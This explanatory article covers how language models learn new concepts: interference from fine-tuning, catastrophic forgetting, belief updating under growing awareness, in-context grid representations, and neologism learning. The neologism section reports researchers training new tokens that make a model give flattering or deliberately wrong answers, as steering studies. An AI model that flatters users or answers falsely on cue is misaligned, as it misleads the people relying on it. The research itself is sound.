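# How AI systems change when they learn new concepts

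## What it means for a model to learn a new concept

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by making these predictions over and over. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then continue teaching it new facts, product names and rules of conduct. Some of this later training introduces a new concept, meaning something the model comes to treat as one kind of thing, with its own properties and relations.

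The same stored numbers in a model help produce its answers about many concepts, such as otters, eggs and tax law. Teaching it about one can therefore change its answers about another, and whoever trained it may never think to check for such changes. Researchers mostly study this through experiments in which they teach a model something whose content they control, then compare its answers and inner workings before and after.

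Invented concepts suit experiments on concept learning because the model can't have learned them already. One example is the plimmet, an imaginary river mammal that looks much like an otter and lays eggs.

### From a word to an answer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An unfamiliar word is usually split into several tokens, perhaps "pl", "im" and "met". For each token, the model stores a vector (a long list of numbers) called an embedding, which it feeds into a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. Partway through the stack, the vector at "met" comes to represent the whole word in its sentence rather than a fragment of its spelling.

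A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. A representation is the pattern of activations that stands for a word, concept or situation. The final layer computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

A model's computation depends on its weights, the stored numbers by which its layers multiply their inputs. Activations, the numbers the layers produce, last only while the model is processing a text, but the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. Training means showing the model an example, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data.

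LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A weight table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A typical LoRA correction to that table is the product of two smaller tables, one with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and the other with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, so the developer trains one number for every 256 in the original.

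Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one distinction from a model's activations, to find out what those activations contain. They might record the activations for a few hundred animal names, fit a weighted sum that is positive for mammals and negative for other animals, and then apply that sum to the activations for "plimmet". A positive result would mean that the representation of the new word carries the information "mammal", but it would not show that the model uses this information when it answers a question.

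### Three ways in

The quickest way to introduce the plimmet is to describe it in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. For example, a user might write that a plimmet is an otter-like river mammal that lays eggs, and then ask whether young plimmets drink milk. The model's weights stay the same, but its activations change because the layers that process the question also draw on the description. The model loses the concept once the prompt no longer includes that description.

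A developer can instead add "plimmet" to the vocabulary as a new token and train only its embedding. The model then processes any text without that token exactly as before, so its old representations don't change. But because the layers stay the same, everything the model learns about plimmets has to fit into one vector that those layers can already use.

Or the developer can write documents about plimmets and fine-tune the model on them, so that the model can use the knowledge without a description in the prompt. But the model also uses the altered weights to process text about otters, eggs and tax law, so the training can affect its answers on those subjects too. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a model was trained on a single odd text, a word from that text began to appear in its answers on other subjects.

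### "Belief" as something to test

If the fine-tuned model answers yes when asked whether plimmets lay eggs, it may only have stored a sentence. A more telling test is whether the claim affects its responses to other prompts. For example, it might list the plimmet with the platypus when asked for egg-laying mammals, or mention a nest in a story about a plimmet family.

Researchers use the word "belief" for a claim that a model relies on in this way, across questions and tasks. This definition can be tested and doesn't assume that the model has a mind. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that even a thermostat has beliefs, if a belief is just a state that carries information, separate from any motive. The study measured how logically consistent models were across related claims, and found belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.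 That finding applies to the models of 2021, but researchers still measure consistency, and in newer tests of "belief depth" they also challenge the model's claim and inspect its activations.

Under this definition, belief comes in degrees. A model can describe plimmets consistently in a quiz but leave out the eggs in a story, and then there may be no single answer to whether it believes in plimmets.

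### Why teaching one thing changes another

The simplest model in which this happens is small enough to work through by hand. Let the output be

f(x) = w · x

where x is a list of numbers that describes an item, w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The output is a score for "lays eggs", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Describe the otter as (1, 0, 0), the plimmet as (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a violin as (0, 0, 1). The overlap of two items is the dot product of their descriptions. Plimmet and otter overlap by 0.8, and the violin overlaps with neither.

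Start with all weights at zero. The model outputs 0 for everything, which is right for the otter and the violin and wrong for the plimmet, by an error e of 1. One step of standard training on the plimmet adds (learning rate) × e × (the plimmet's description) to the weights. The output for any old item therefore changes by

(learning rate) × e × (overlap of the old item with the new one).

With a learning rate of 0.5, the otter's score moves by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The model is now almost halfway to outputting that otters lay eggs, even though nobody mentioned otters. The violin's score moves by 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 0.

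| Training | Plimmet (should be 1) | Otter (should be 0) | Violin (should be 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step on the plimmet alone | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ten steps on the plimmet alone | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Ten steps on all three together | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Thirty steps on all three together | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

The lower rows show that the damage is avoidable. The weights (0, 1.67, 0), for example, get all three items right because they put no weight on what the plimmet shares with the otter, only on what sets it apart. Training on the plimmet alone never reaches such weights, because it doesn't penalize a rise in the otter's score. Mixing in the old items adds that penalty, but training then takes many more steps.

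Overlap can also be useful. Suppose the score had been for "has fur", and the model already had the otter right, with weights of (1, 0, 0). The plimmet would then score 0.8 before the model had been taught anything about it. The same overlap produces both generalization and interference (the loss of performance on one thing through training on another).

In a deep network, the last layer works on activations that earlier layers compute with their own learned weights, so training also changes the overlaps between items. Two animals that start far apart can end up close together, and training on one of them can change the distance again. The formula still holds approximately for a small enough step if "overlap" means the overlap between the two items' gradients. An item's gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the output for that item.

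Recent work on large models fits this account. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on questions it had answered incorrectly. The model learned them but forgot some it had previously answered correctly, with both LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning. It mostly forgot old questions whose gradients pointed most strongly against those of the new ones, so a step that reduced the error on a new question increased it on an old one.

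*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tests the overlap account of forgetting against two other explanations. If fine-tuning teaches a model a general habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer, the harm should be much the same whatever the new facts are about. If the model is running out of capacity, the harm should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. If overlap is to blame, the harm should be concentrated in knowledge that resembles the new facts. The paper varied overlap and scale independently in synthetic data and concluded that overlap in meaning drives the interference. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, likewise found that related concepts interfere with one another more than unrelated ones do.

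### Sums, cardinals and penguins

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network can rapidly lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new, which they called catastrophic interference. They trained a small network on the seventeen "ones" sums (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right, then trained it only on the "twos". According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network's score on the ones fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, and to 1 per cent five rounds later. By the fifteenth round, it got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

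How much the network had lost depends on how forgetting is measured. Other researchers found that a network that fails every old question can sometimes relearn the material very quickly, so much of it must have survived in the weights. Later work found exceptions. French attributed forgetting to overlap between internal representations, and reported that networks forget less when only a few units are active for each item. These networks also generalize less well to new items, as expected if overlap is responsible for both forgetting and generalization.

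In 1995 the psychologist James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain uses two learning systems, one fast and one slow. The hippocampus stores a new experience at once, then replays it to the slower neocortex between reminders of older knowledge. Their simulations used a small network that learned facts about two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Given "robin can", it had to switch on the units for "grow", "move" and "fly". The network learned to distinguish plants from animals first, then birds from fish, and individual species last.

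The effect of teaching such a network about a new animal depends on the animal. McClelland (2013) tested this in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, and McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) review and explain the experiment in *Integration of new information in memory*. The trained network was given one of three new animals: a typical bird (labelled a cardinal), a typical fish (a trout), or a penguin, which was classed as a bird but had the abilities of a fish. It was trained on only two facts about each animal, what it is and what it can do, without retraining on the old material.

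The network learned the cardinal and the trout quickly, with hardly any damage to what it had learned before. It also gave correct answers about their other bird or fish features, which it had not been taught. The penguin took much longer to learn and did far more damage, because learning it required changes to the weights that all the animals shared. Both facts about the cardinal moved its representation towards those of the known birds, and the error vanished once it got there, before the shared weights had changed much. The two facts about the penguin pulled its representation in opposite directions, so it settled between the birds and the fish, and the network had to change the shared weights to produce the right answers from there. Afterwards, it tended to classify the fish as birds and to answer that the birds could not fly.

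The result for the cardinal slightly overstates how easily the network learns new concepts. This cardinal had exactly the same properties as the robin, so the network only had to learn where it belonged among the concepts it already had. A plimmet is more like the penguin, as are most concepts that people would bother to teach.

McClelland and colleagues also make the point mathematically, for a simplified kind of deep network. Knowledge about a family of items breaks down into separate dimensions, roughly one for each fork in the family tree. The network can learn the part of a new item that lies along known dimensions quickly, without revisiting old material. It has to learn any part that requires a new dimension slowly, mixed with old items, but those can be the new item's close relatives. Likewise, in the table above, the mix had to include the otter but could have left out the violin.

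### What a good update would do

After a good lesson about the plimmet, a model would infer what follows from it. It would expect plimmets to have nests, and it would drop any rule that the platypus and the echidna are the only mammals that lay eggs. Its answers about otters giving birth and about violins would not change. It is difficult to say in general which answers should change.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, has a precise proposal for one part of this. It comes from work on people who become aware of a possibility they had never considered, and it was not made with AI systems in mind. The standard theory of rational belief, Bayesianism, covers someone who learns that a possibility already on the list is true. It has no obvious instruction for someone whose list gets longer. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, supply one.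 Probability should flow to the new possibilities from all the old ones in proportion, so that the relative odds of the old ones stay the same. If A and B are two old possibilities that exclude each other, P is the probability before and P⁺ the probability after, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Suppose a walker finds eggs on a riverbank and puts the chances at 0.6 for a duck and 0.4 for a turtle. Then she hears that plimmets exist, and gives them a chance of 0.1. The duck should drop to 0.54 and the turtle to 0.36, which are still odds of three to two. (The rule doesn't say how much the plimmet should get.)

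A developer can satisfy the rule by adding a word to a language model's list of possible next words and changing nothing else. This works because softmax makes the odds between two possible next words depend only on the difference between their logits. If the developer adds "plimmet", then in any text that does not already contain it, "duck" and "turtle" both become less likely, but the odds between them stay the same. Training that changes shared weights may change those odds.

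Reverse Bayesianism is hard to defend as a general law of rationality, though, because a new concept can itself be evidence about old questions. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone whose partner claims to be working late. The person then sees the partner slip into their best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person had never considered. The person can now rationally think an affair less likely than before relative to another old possibility, that the two are just good friends. A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the person's awareness first grew without changing these odds, and that a separate piece of learning then changed them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since nothing would prompt the second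 step.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes two more revealing cases. In the first, a guest in a flat hears singing from the shower. She has considered only two possible singers, Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord, and she gives each a probability of one half. Then it occurs to her that there may be a second tenant. Her probabilities for Bob and the landlord should both fall but stay equal, so she should think it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant. In the second case, someone gives heads and tails a probability of one half each for a fair coin, and assumes that the tails side shows a lion. He then learns that some coins show Stonehenge on that side. His probability for heads should stay at one half, and only his probability for the lion should fall.

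The two cases have the same form and the same starting probabilities but call for different updates, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can get both right. The right update depends on background knowledge about flats and coins, which Mahtani locates in attitudes people hold towards possibilities they aren't consciously considering. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that we need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes before we can say how belief should extend to it. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism could handle new possibilities all along.

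The rule is still useful for testing a language model, as long as a departure from it is treated as a reason to look closer and not as proof of a fault. If the model was taught only that plimmets exist and lay eggs, and its odds between duck and turtle have changed, the training has probably affected beliefs it shouldn't have. But if the model was also taught that plimmets drive turtles away from rivers, the odds should change, and a model that kept them at three to two would have failed to use that information.

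## Familiar words given new meanings in a prompt

When a prompt gives a familiar word a new role, researchers can track how the word's representation changes as the model reads.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in their paper *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed sixteen everyday, largely unrelated words, including "apple", "sand", "opera" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. The model reads only a random walk across the grid, which starts on one word and keeps stepping to a random neighbour above, below, left or right: "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and so on for up to 1,400 words.

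After each word, the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, predicts the next one. Its score is the total probability it assigns to the current word's neighbours. A word has three neighbours on average, so random guessing among the sixteen words would score about 19 per cent. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) repeated the experiment, and the score rose to about 90 per cent after roughly a thousand words. Within this prompt, "apple" has gained a new meaning of sorts, as the thing next to "bird" and "house". Park and colleagues took the idea from conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts.

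### How the grid comes into view

Park and colleagues looked at the activations in layer 26 of the model's 32. At a given point in the walk they took the most recent 50 words, found every place where "apple" occurred among them, and averaged the activations at those places into a single list of 4,096 numbers. They did the same for the other fifteen words. (A stretch of 50 words may miss a few of the sixteen, so they ran sixteen walks together, each starting from a different word.)

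The result is sixteen points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. The first two directions are used to plot the points in two dimensions. The plot shows no grid early in the walk, but by 1,400 words it shows a recognizable, slightly crooked one. The grid has wider spacing in the middle than at the edges because the walk passes through the middle words more often.

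The change also depends on the layer. In another version, the words were arranged in a ring, and the model read random pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange", both fruits, were close together in layer 6, but by about layer 26 they were on opposite sides of a circle, matching their positions in the ring.

### Scoring the fit

Pictures of this sort can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

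E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is the sum of the squared distances between the average activations of each pair of neighbours, so it is low when neighbours have similar representations.

Suppose that only three words stand in a row, "apple", "bird" and "milk", and that each representation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 3 and 1, the first link contributes (0 − 3)² = 9 and the second (3 − 1)² = 4, which makes 13. If they are 0, 1 and 2, each link contributes 1, which makes 2. (Strictly, the formula runs over each pair in both orders and gives 26 and 4, but nothing hangs on the factor of two.)

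The energy would fall to zero if all three words had the same number, but the model would then have lost the difference between them and would not have learned a map. Shrinking all the distances also lowers the energy without improving the order. To correct for scale, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, neighbours or not. The paper also uses distance correlation, which compares the distance between two representations with the number of steps between the two words on the grid.

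| Numbers for the three words | Energy | Energy divided by all squared distances | Distance correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 3, 1 | 13 | 0.93 | −0.87 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

In Park and colleagues' runs, the words' representations stayed apart. The energy never fell to zero, and it followed a similar course, with more noise, after they rescaled the representations in a way that makes collapse impossible. They also proved that if representations minimize the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components are the network's spectral embedding, the coordinates mathematicians use to draw a network on a flat page. This explains why a grid should appear in the plot. For the grid, the measured components matched these coordinates with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

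The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

### How much of it is copying

There is a duller way to do well at this task, which is to look back to where "apple" last came up and repeat whatever followed it. Park and colleagues compared the model with a copier that needs to have seen a word once. If the context is l random draws from n words, the chance that a given word is among them is

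1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

For 25 words, that comes to 64 per cent after 25 draws and 98 per cent after 100. The model's accuracy instead rose very slowly at first and then sharply, and the sharp rise came later on larger grids. A model that copied only what it had seen at least twice wouldn't fit this curve either.

This rules out a model that copies perfectly after one or two examples, but not one that copies badly at first and improves with more examples. Arditi argues that a well-known mechanism of the second kind, the induction circuit, solves the task. It consists of two types of attention head, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Previous-token heads give each position information about the word before it. Induction heads then use this information to find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, and raise their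 probability. Every step of the walk joins two neighbours, so any word the circuit retrieves is a valid answer.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. When Arditi switched off the 32 that behave most like induction heads, accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 40. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads lowered it to about 30 per cent, while switching off 32 other heads at random left it at about 85.

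The circuit may also produce the grid in the plots. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so a previous-token head keeps mixing each word's representation with those of its neighbours. Arditi gave sixteen words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this mixing was enough to produce a clear grid when the vectors were plotted. On this account, the grid is a by-product of copying, and the model doesn't need it to make its predictions. Arditi notes that the explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text and so the grid should appear much earlier than it does.

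Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the model uses the grid by removing the three directions in the activations that held most of it. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent to 70, while removing three random directions made no difference. Park and colleagues had found something similar when they shifted the current word's first two coordinates to those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent without the shift. The model relies mostly on copying here, but it also makes some use of the grid.

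### Old and new meanings side by side

Unlike the sixteen words in the grid, the days of the week have strong ties to one another that could compete with a new arrangement. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the days as a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled them onto a new ring, in which Monday's neighbours might be Thursday and Saturday, and gave the model neighbouring pairs from it. The first two principal components still showed the days in calendar order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring.

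Yet with enough pairs, the model predicted neighbours on the new ring. Its first predictions followed the calendar, but such predictions soon became rarer. The Dirichlet energy for the new ring fell only in the third and fourth components.

The model added the new order of the days and kept the old one, as it would need to do to read "in this game Thursday comes after Monday, and we play it every Sunday". The new order did not show in the first two principal components, so someone who looked only at those would have concluded that the prompt had no effect on the days. Principal components are ranked by how widely the points spread along them, which need not match how much the model relies on them. The answers alone might have suggested that the model had lost the calendar order.

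A model can also hold two new structures at once. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring, using the same sixteen words for both. With equal amounts of each, the grid and the ring appeared in separate sets of directions in Llama's activations, at right angles to each other. They argue that copying alone would have produced a single blend. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations while the model read a ring walk moved its predictions 45 per cent of the way towards the grid. They conclude that copying and a representation of the whole structure work together. The ring runs fit this conclusion less well, because their normalized energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, when a better-organized ring should have lowered it.

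Words that occur together end up with more similar representations in the graph experiments, but they don't always do so elsewhere. In *Non-Monotonic Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Kolling and Toneva (2025) repeated pairs of tokens in prompts to six models. They chose the pairs by the initial cosine similarity of their representations, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. After three to eight repetitions, the models could predict one token from the other with high and stable accuracy. In that stable phase, the representations of pairs that started with moderate similarity, between 0.6 and 0.75, had become significantly less similar.

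Psychologists have proposed the same U-shaped pattern for human memory in the non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis. One explanation is that moderately similar memories compete, and suppressing the competitor makes the two more distinct. It isn't clear that this happens in the models. Kolling and Toneva measured the last layer, whose activations largely determine the next token. After learning, the model predicts each token of a pair after seeing the other, so the two tokens' activations may differ partly because the predictions differ.

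### Inert and deployable representations

Whatever produces the grid, it would be most useful if the model could apply it to a new task. Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. They call it inert if a researcher can read it from the activations but it plays no such role. A linear probe can't distinguish the two. A flexibly deployable representation is also deployable in contexts other than the one that produced it.

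Their first test changes the task as little as possible. In the Prefilled condition, they put the random walk at the start of the model's own reply for the model to continue. In the Instruction condition, the walk is in the user's message and the model gives the next word in its reply, so only a few formatting tokens separate the two. They tested four open-weight models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and OLMo-2-13B. All did well in the Prefilled condition and struggled in the Instruction condition, even though their representations fitted the grid as well or slightly better in the Instruction condition. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 words didn't help.

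Arditi's copying circuit would explain this, because it looks up what followed the current token earlier in the prompt, and in the Instruction condition the current token is a formatting token.

In the second test, adaptive world modelling, the walk is followed by a few examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it on the grid, and then a new word for the model to pair. The right answer never directly follows that word in the walk, so the model can't copy it and has to work it out from the layout. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40 per cent right, both with this rule and with a one-step version. That is a poor score for the one-step rule, since picking at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would get 33 per cent.

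When Lepori and colleagues left out the walk and listed the words with their coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent. So the models could often apply the rule when they were given the grid, but failed when they had to infer it. The representations of the words also fitted the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had partial success. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading models in 2025. Some did fairly well when the words stood in a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes once the prompt described the grid. They usually recognized a grid of the right size when asked what structure lay behind a walk, but that is easier than knowing where each word goes.

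These failures depend heavily on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples before the same kind of task. Each example had its own walk over a grid with the words in different places, followed by the rule and the right answer. With up to 32 such examples, accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. It improved even when the examples came from a network of a different shape. Lepori and colleagues had seen little benefit from three worked examples that all used the same words in the same places.

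In the Qwen3 models that Matsutani and colleagues analysed, a probe could recover the grid equally well with and without the examples, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed. But with the examples, the map was in a different set of directions, nearly at right angles to the old ones. Erasing the map, compared with erasing random directions, also did more damage with the examples than without them. This suggests that the map had moved to where later computation could use it. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports a set of directions that keeps its structure across contexts and plays a causal part in a model's inferences. So even when a representation is inert in one prompt, the same model may use much the same information in another.

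### Beliefs that lie on a curve

A word's place on a grid is simple to learn and has a right answer, but models also use prompts to estimate quantities they have to remain uncertain about. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), such as 533, 460, 689, 432. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the curve, with the right mean and spread. Sarfati and colleagues call this the model's belief about the distribution, which is a narrower sense of "belief" than a claim the model relies on across many tasks.

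They repeated this with means from 300 to 700, and the activations formed a smooth curve with similar means next to each other. When they varied the spread and kept the mean fixed, the activations formed a second curve at right angles to the first. Mathematicians call smooth curves and surfaces like these manifolds.

The distribution then changed without warning. The first thousand numbers had a mean of 300 and the later ones a mean of 700, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 100 throughout. The mean of the model's predictions soon moved to 700. Their spread first became much wider, then took about 300 tokens to settle back. A statistician who assumed that all the numbers came from one distribution would estimate a mean of only 392 after 300 of the new numbers. The model seems to discount the old numbers rather than average them in. When the distribution kept switching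 back and forth, the model adapted faster each time.

The curvature matters when someone tries to change such a belief by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The usual method is to subtract the average activations for a mean of 300 from those for a mean of 700 and add a fraction of the difference. Adding half of it to the activations for 300 should produce a mean of 500. But when this straight-line steering had brought the mean to 500, the spread was much too wide.

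This happens because the activations for the means in between lie on a curve, and a straight line between its ends leaves that curve. Halfway along the line, the activations are unlike any that a list of numbers with a spread of 100 would produce, and the model's output has the wrong shape. When Sarfati and colleagues steered along the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

They worked only with numbers, where the right belief is easy to specify. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to ordinary prose. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, the sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down,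 and both reverse once he rescues them.

They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations as it read only the story, without a question about emotions. The typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the activations already represented the story's mood before any question about it. The layout of the six emotions also closely matched one that psychologists had drawn up from people's ratings of emotion words, which arranges emotions by how pleasant and intense they are.

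Steering had side effects here too. Pushing the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Bigelow and colleagues could partly predict these effects from the layout, because steering towards one emotion tended to affect nearby emotions more (a correlation of 0.65). When they instead used arbitrary concepts with no clear layout, steering affected the intended concept less and the others more.

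## A new word added to a model that is otherwise left unchanged

A meaning given in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt. A developer can make the meaning permanent, without retraining the model, by storing it in a new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed this as a way for people and language models to share concepts that have no English word. The method is called neologism learning, because a neologism is a newly coined word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) then tested it in depth.

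### Training one vector

Suppose a developer wants a new word to stand for flattering answers. The developer adds it to the vocabulary as a single token, written here as ~flattery, and gives it a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. Hewitt and colleagues copied the embedding of "single" for this word and the embedding of "accurate" for their words for length. They then froze every number in the model except the new words' embeddings.

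The training examples are ordinary questions with a request at the end, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~flattery answer." Each comes with a chosen answer that flatters the user and a rejected one of the kind the model gives by default. The examples never define the word. Training only adjusts its embedding, e, to reduce the average loss over all the examples:

min over e of the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

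Here x is the question with its request, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss L depends on how far training has changed the probability of each answer. For an answer y, let

r(y) = β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where p₀ is the answer's probability before training, p is its probability now, and β is a constant, 0.2 in the first experiments. So r is positive if the answer has become more likely. The loss is

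L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) − log σ(r(y⁺))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign inside the first term that looks like a misprint.)

The first term comes from direct preference optimization, a common way to train models on pairs of answers. It falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this term can improve even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's likelihood drops faster. The second term discourages this. Before training, both values of r are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If r(y⁺) rises to 1 and r(y⁻) stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.63. If they fall to −1 and −2 instead, the first term improves by the same amount, but the total loss rises to 1.63.

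### How well the words worked

Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google. They had a stronger model answer 700 varied questions three times each in the desired way, then tested the trained words on 100 other questions. Their main score is the share of the gap between Gemma's default behaviour and the training answers that was closed.

| Concept | Measure | Default | Training answers | With the new word | Gap closed |
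| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short answers | words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | rating, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answers | rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

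The average is 92 per cent, or 101 per cent without the long answers. Training the word to make the chosen answers more likely, without using rejected ones, closed only 70 per cent of the gap.

It isn't clear why long answers lagged. A paragraph of English instructions asking for "exceptionally extensive" answers closed only 39 per cent of the gap, so the frozen model may be the limit rather than the new word. But English instructions are not always a good guide to what a model can do. When Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim asked an even smaller Gemma for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, it never complied, but it often did when they replaced "ensure" with a trained word in the same request.

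The next five concepts came from AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering models, and included references to islands and forms of the word "write". A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, on fluency and on whether it followed the instruction. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero. Answers scored between 1.54 and 1.91 with the new words, between 1.72 and 1.92 when the prompt spelled the concept out, and at most 0.4 when the prompt left it out. Gemma had written the training answers for these concepts, so it could already express them.

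A trained word can work less well than a written instruction. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a word for child-friendly answers on the Mistral 7B model. The word closed 69 per cent of the gap, compared with 86 per cent for a written instruction and 60 per cent for LoRA fine-tuning. However, they hadn't looked for the best LoRA settings, and one of their fine-tuned models kept repeating itself.

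### Asking the model what the word means

Gemma was given no definition of these words, but Hewitt and colleagues found that it could often produce one, which they call self-verbalization. In the simplest version, they asked for synonyms. They also wrote a questionnaire of twelve prompts, such as "Before you answer, describe what ~wrong responses are", and supplied the first few words of each reply so that Gemma would comply with the request. For the word trained on wrong answers, one reply described "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the twelve replies into one instruction.

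A fluent description might still be invented, so the researchers put it in the word's place in the prompt and measured how far the answers changed. They call this test plug-in evaluation. The long descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 25 per cent for the first synonym and 39 per cent for the best one.

The 83 per cent figure makes the descriptions look somewhat better than they are. The description for ~wrong scored 127 per cent, but it was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, whereas the training answers came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. A rating of wrongness alone doesn't capture this difference.

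Some of the synonyms reflect a new word's starting point more than its training. For ~like, the word that fills answers with "like", Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". These fit "single", the word whose embedding ~like started from, and none closed more than 5 per cent of the gap. For ~flattery, which also started from "single", Gemma gave "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique", which seem to blend the old meaning with the new one. The long description of ~like closed 32 per cent of the gap, but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini had only detected how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies. If so, the useful information came from Gemma's behaviour rather than its description of itself.

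### "Give me a lack answer"

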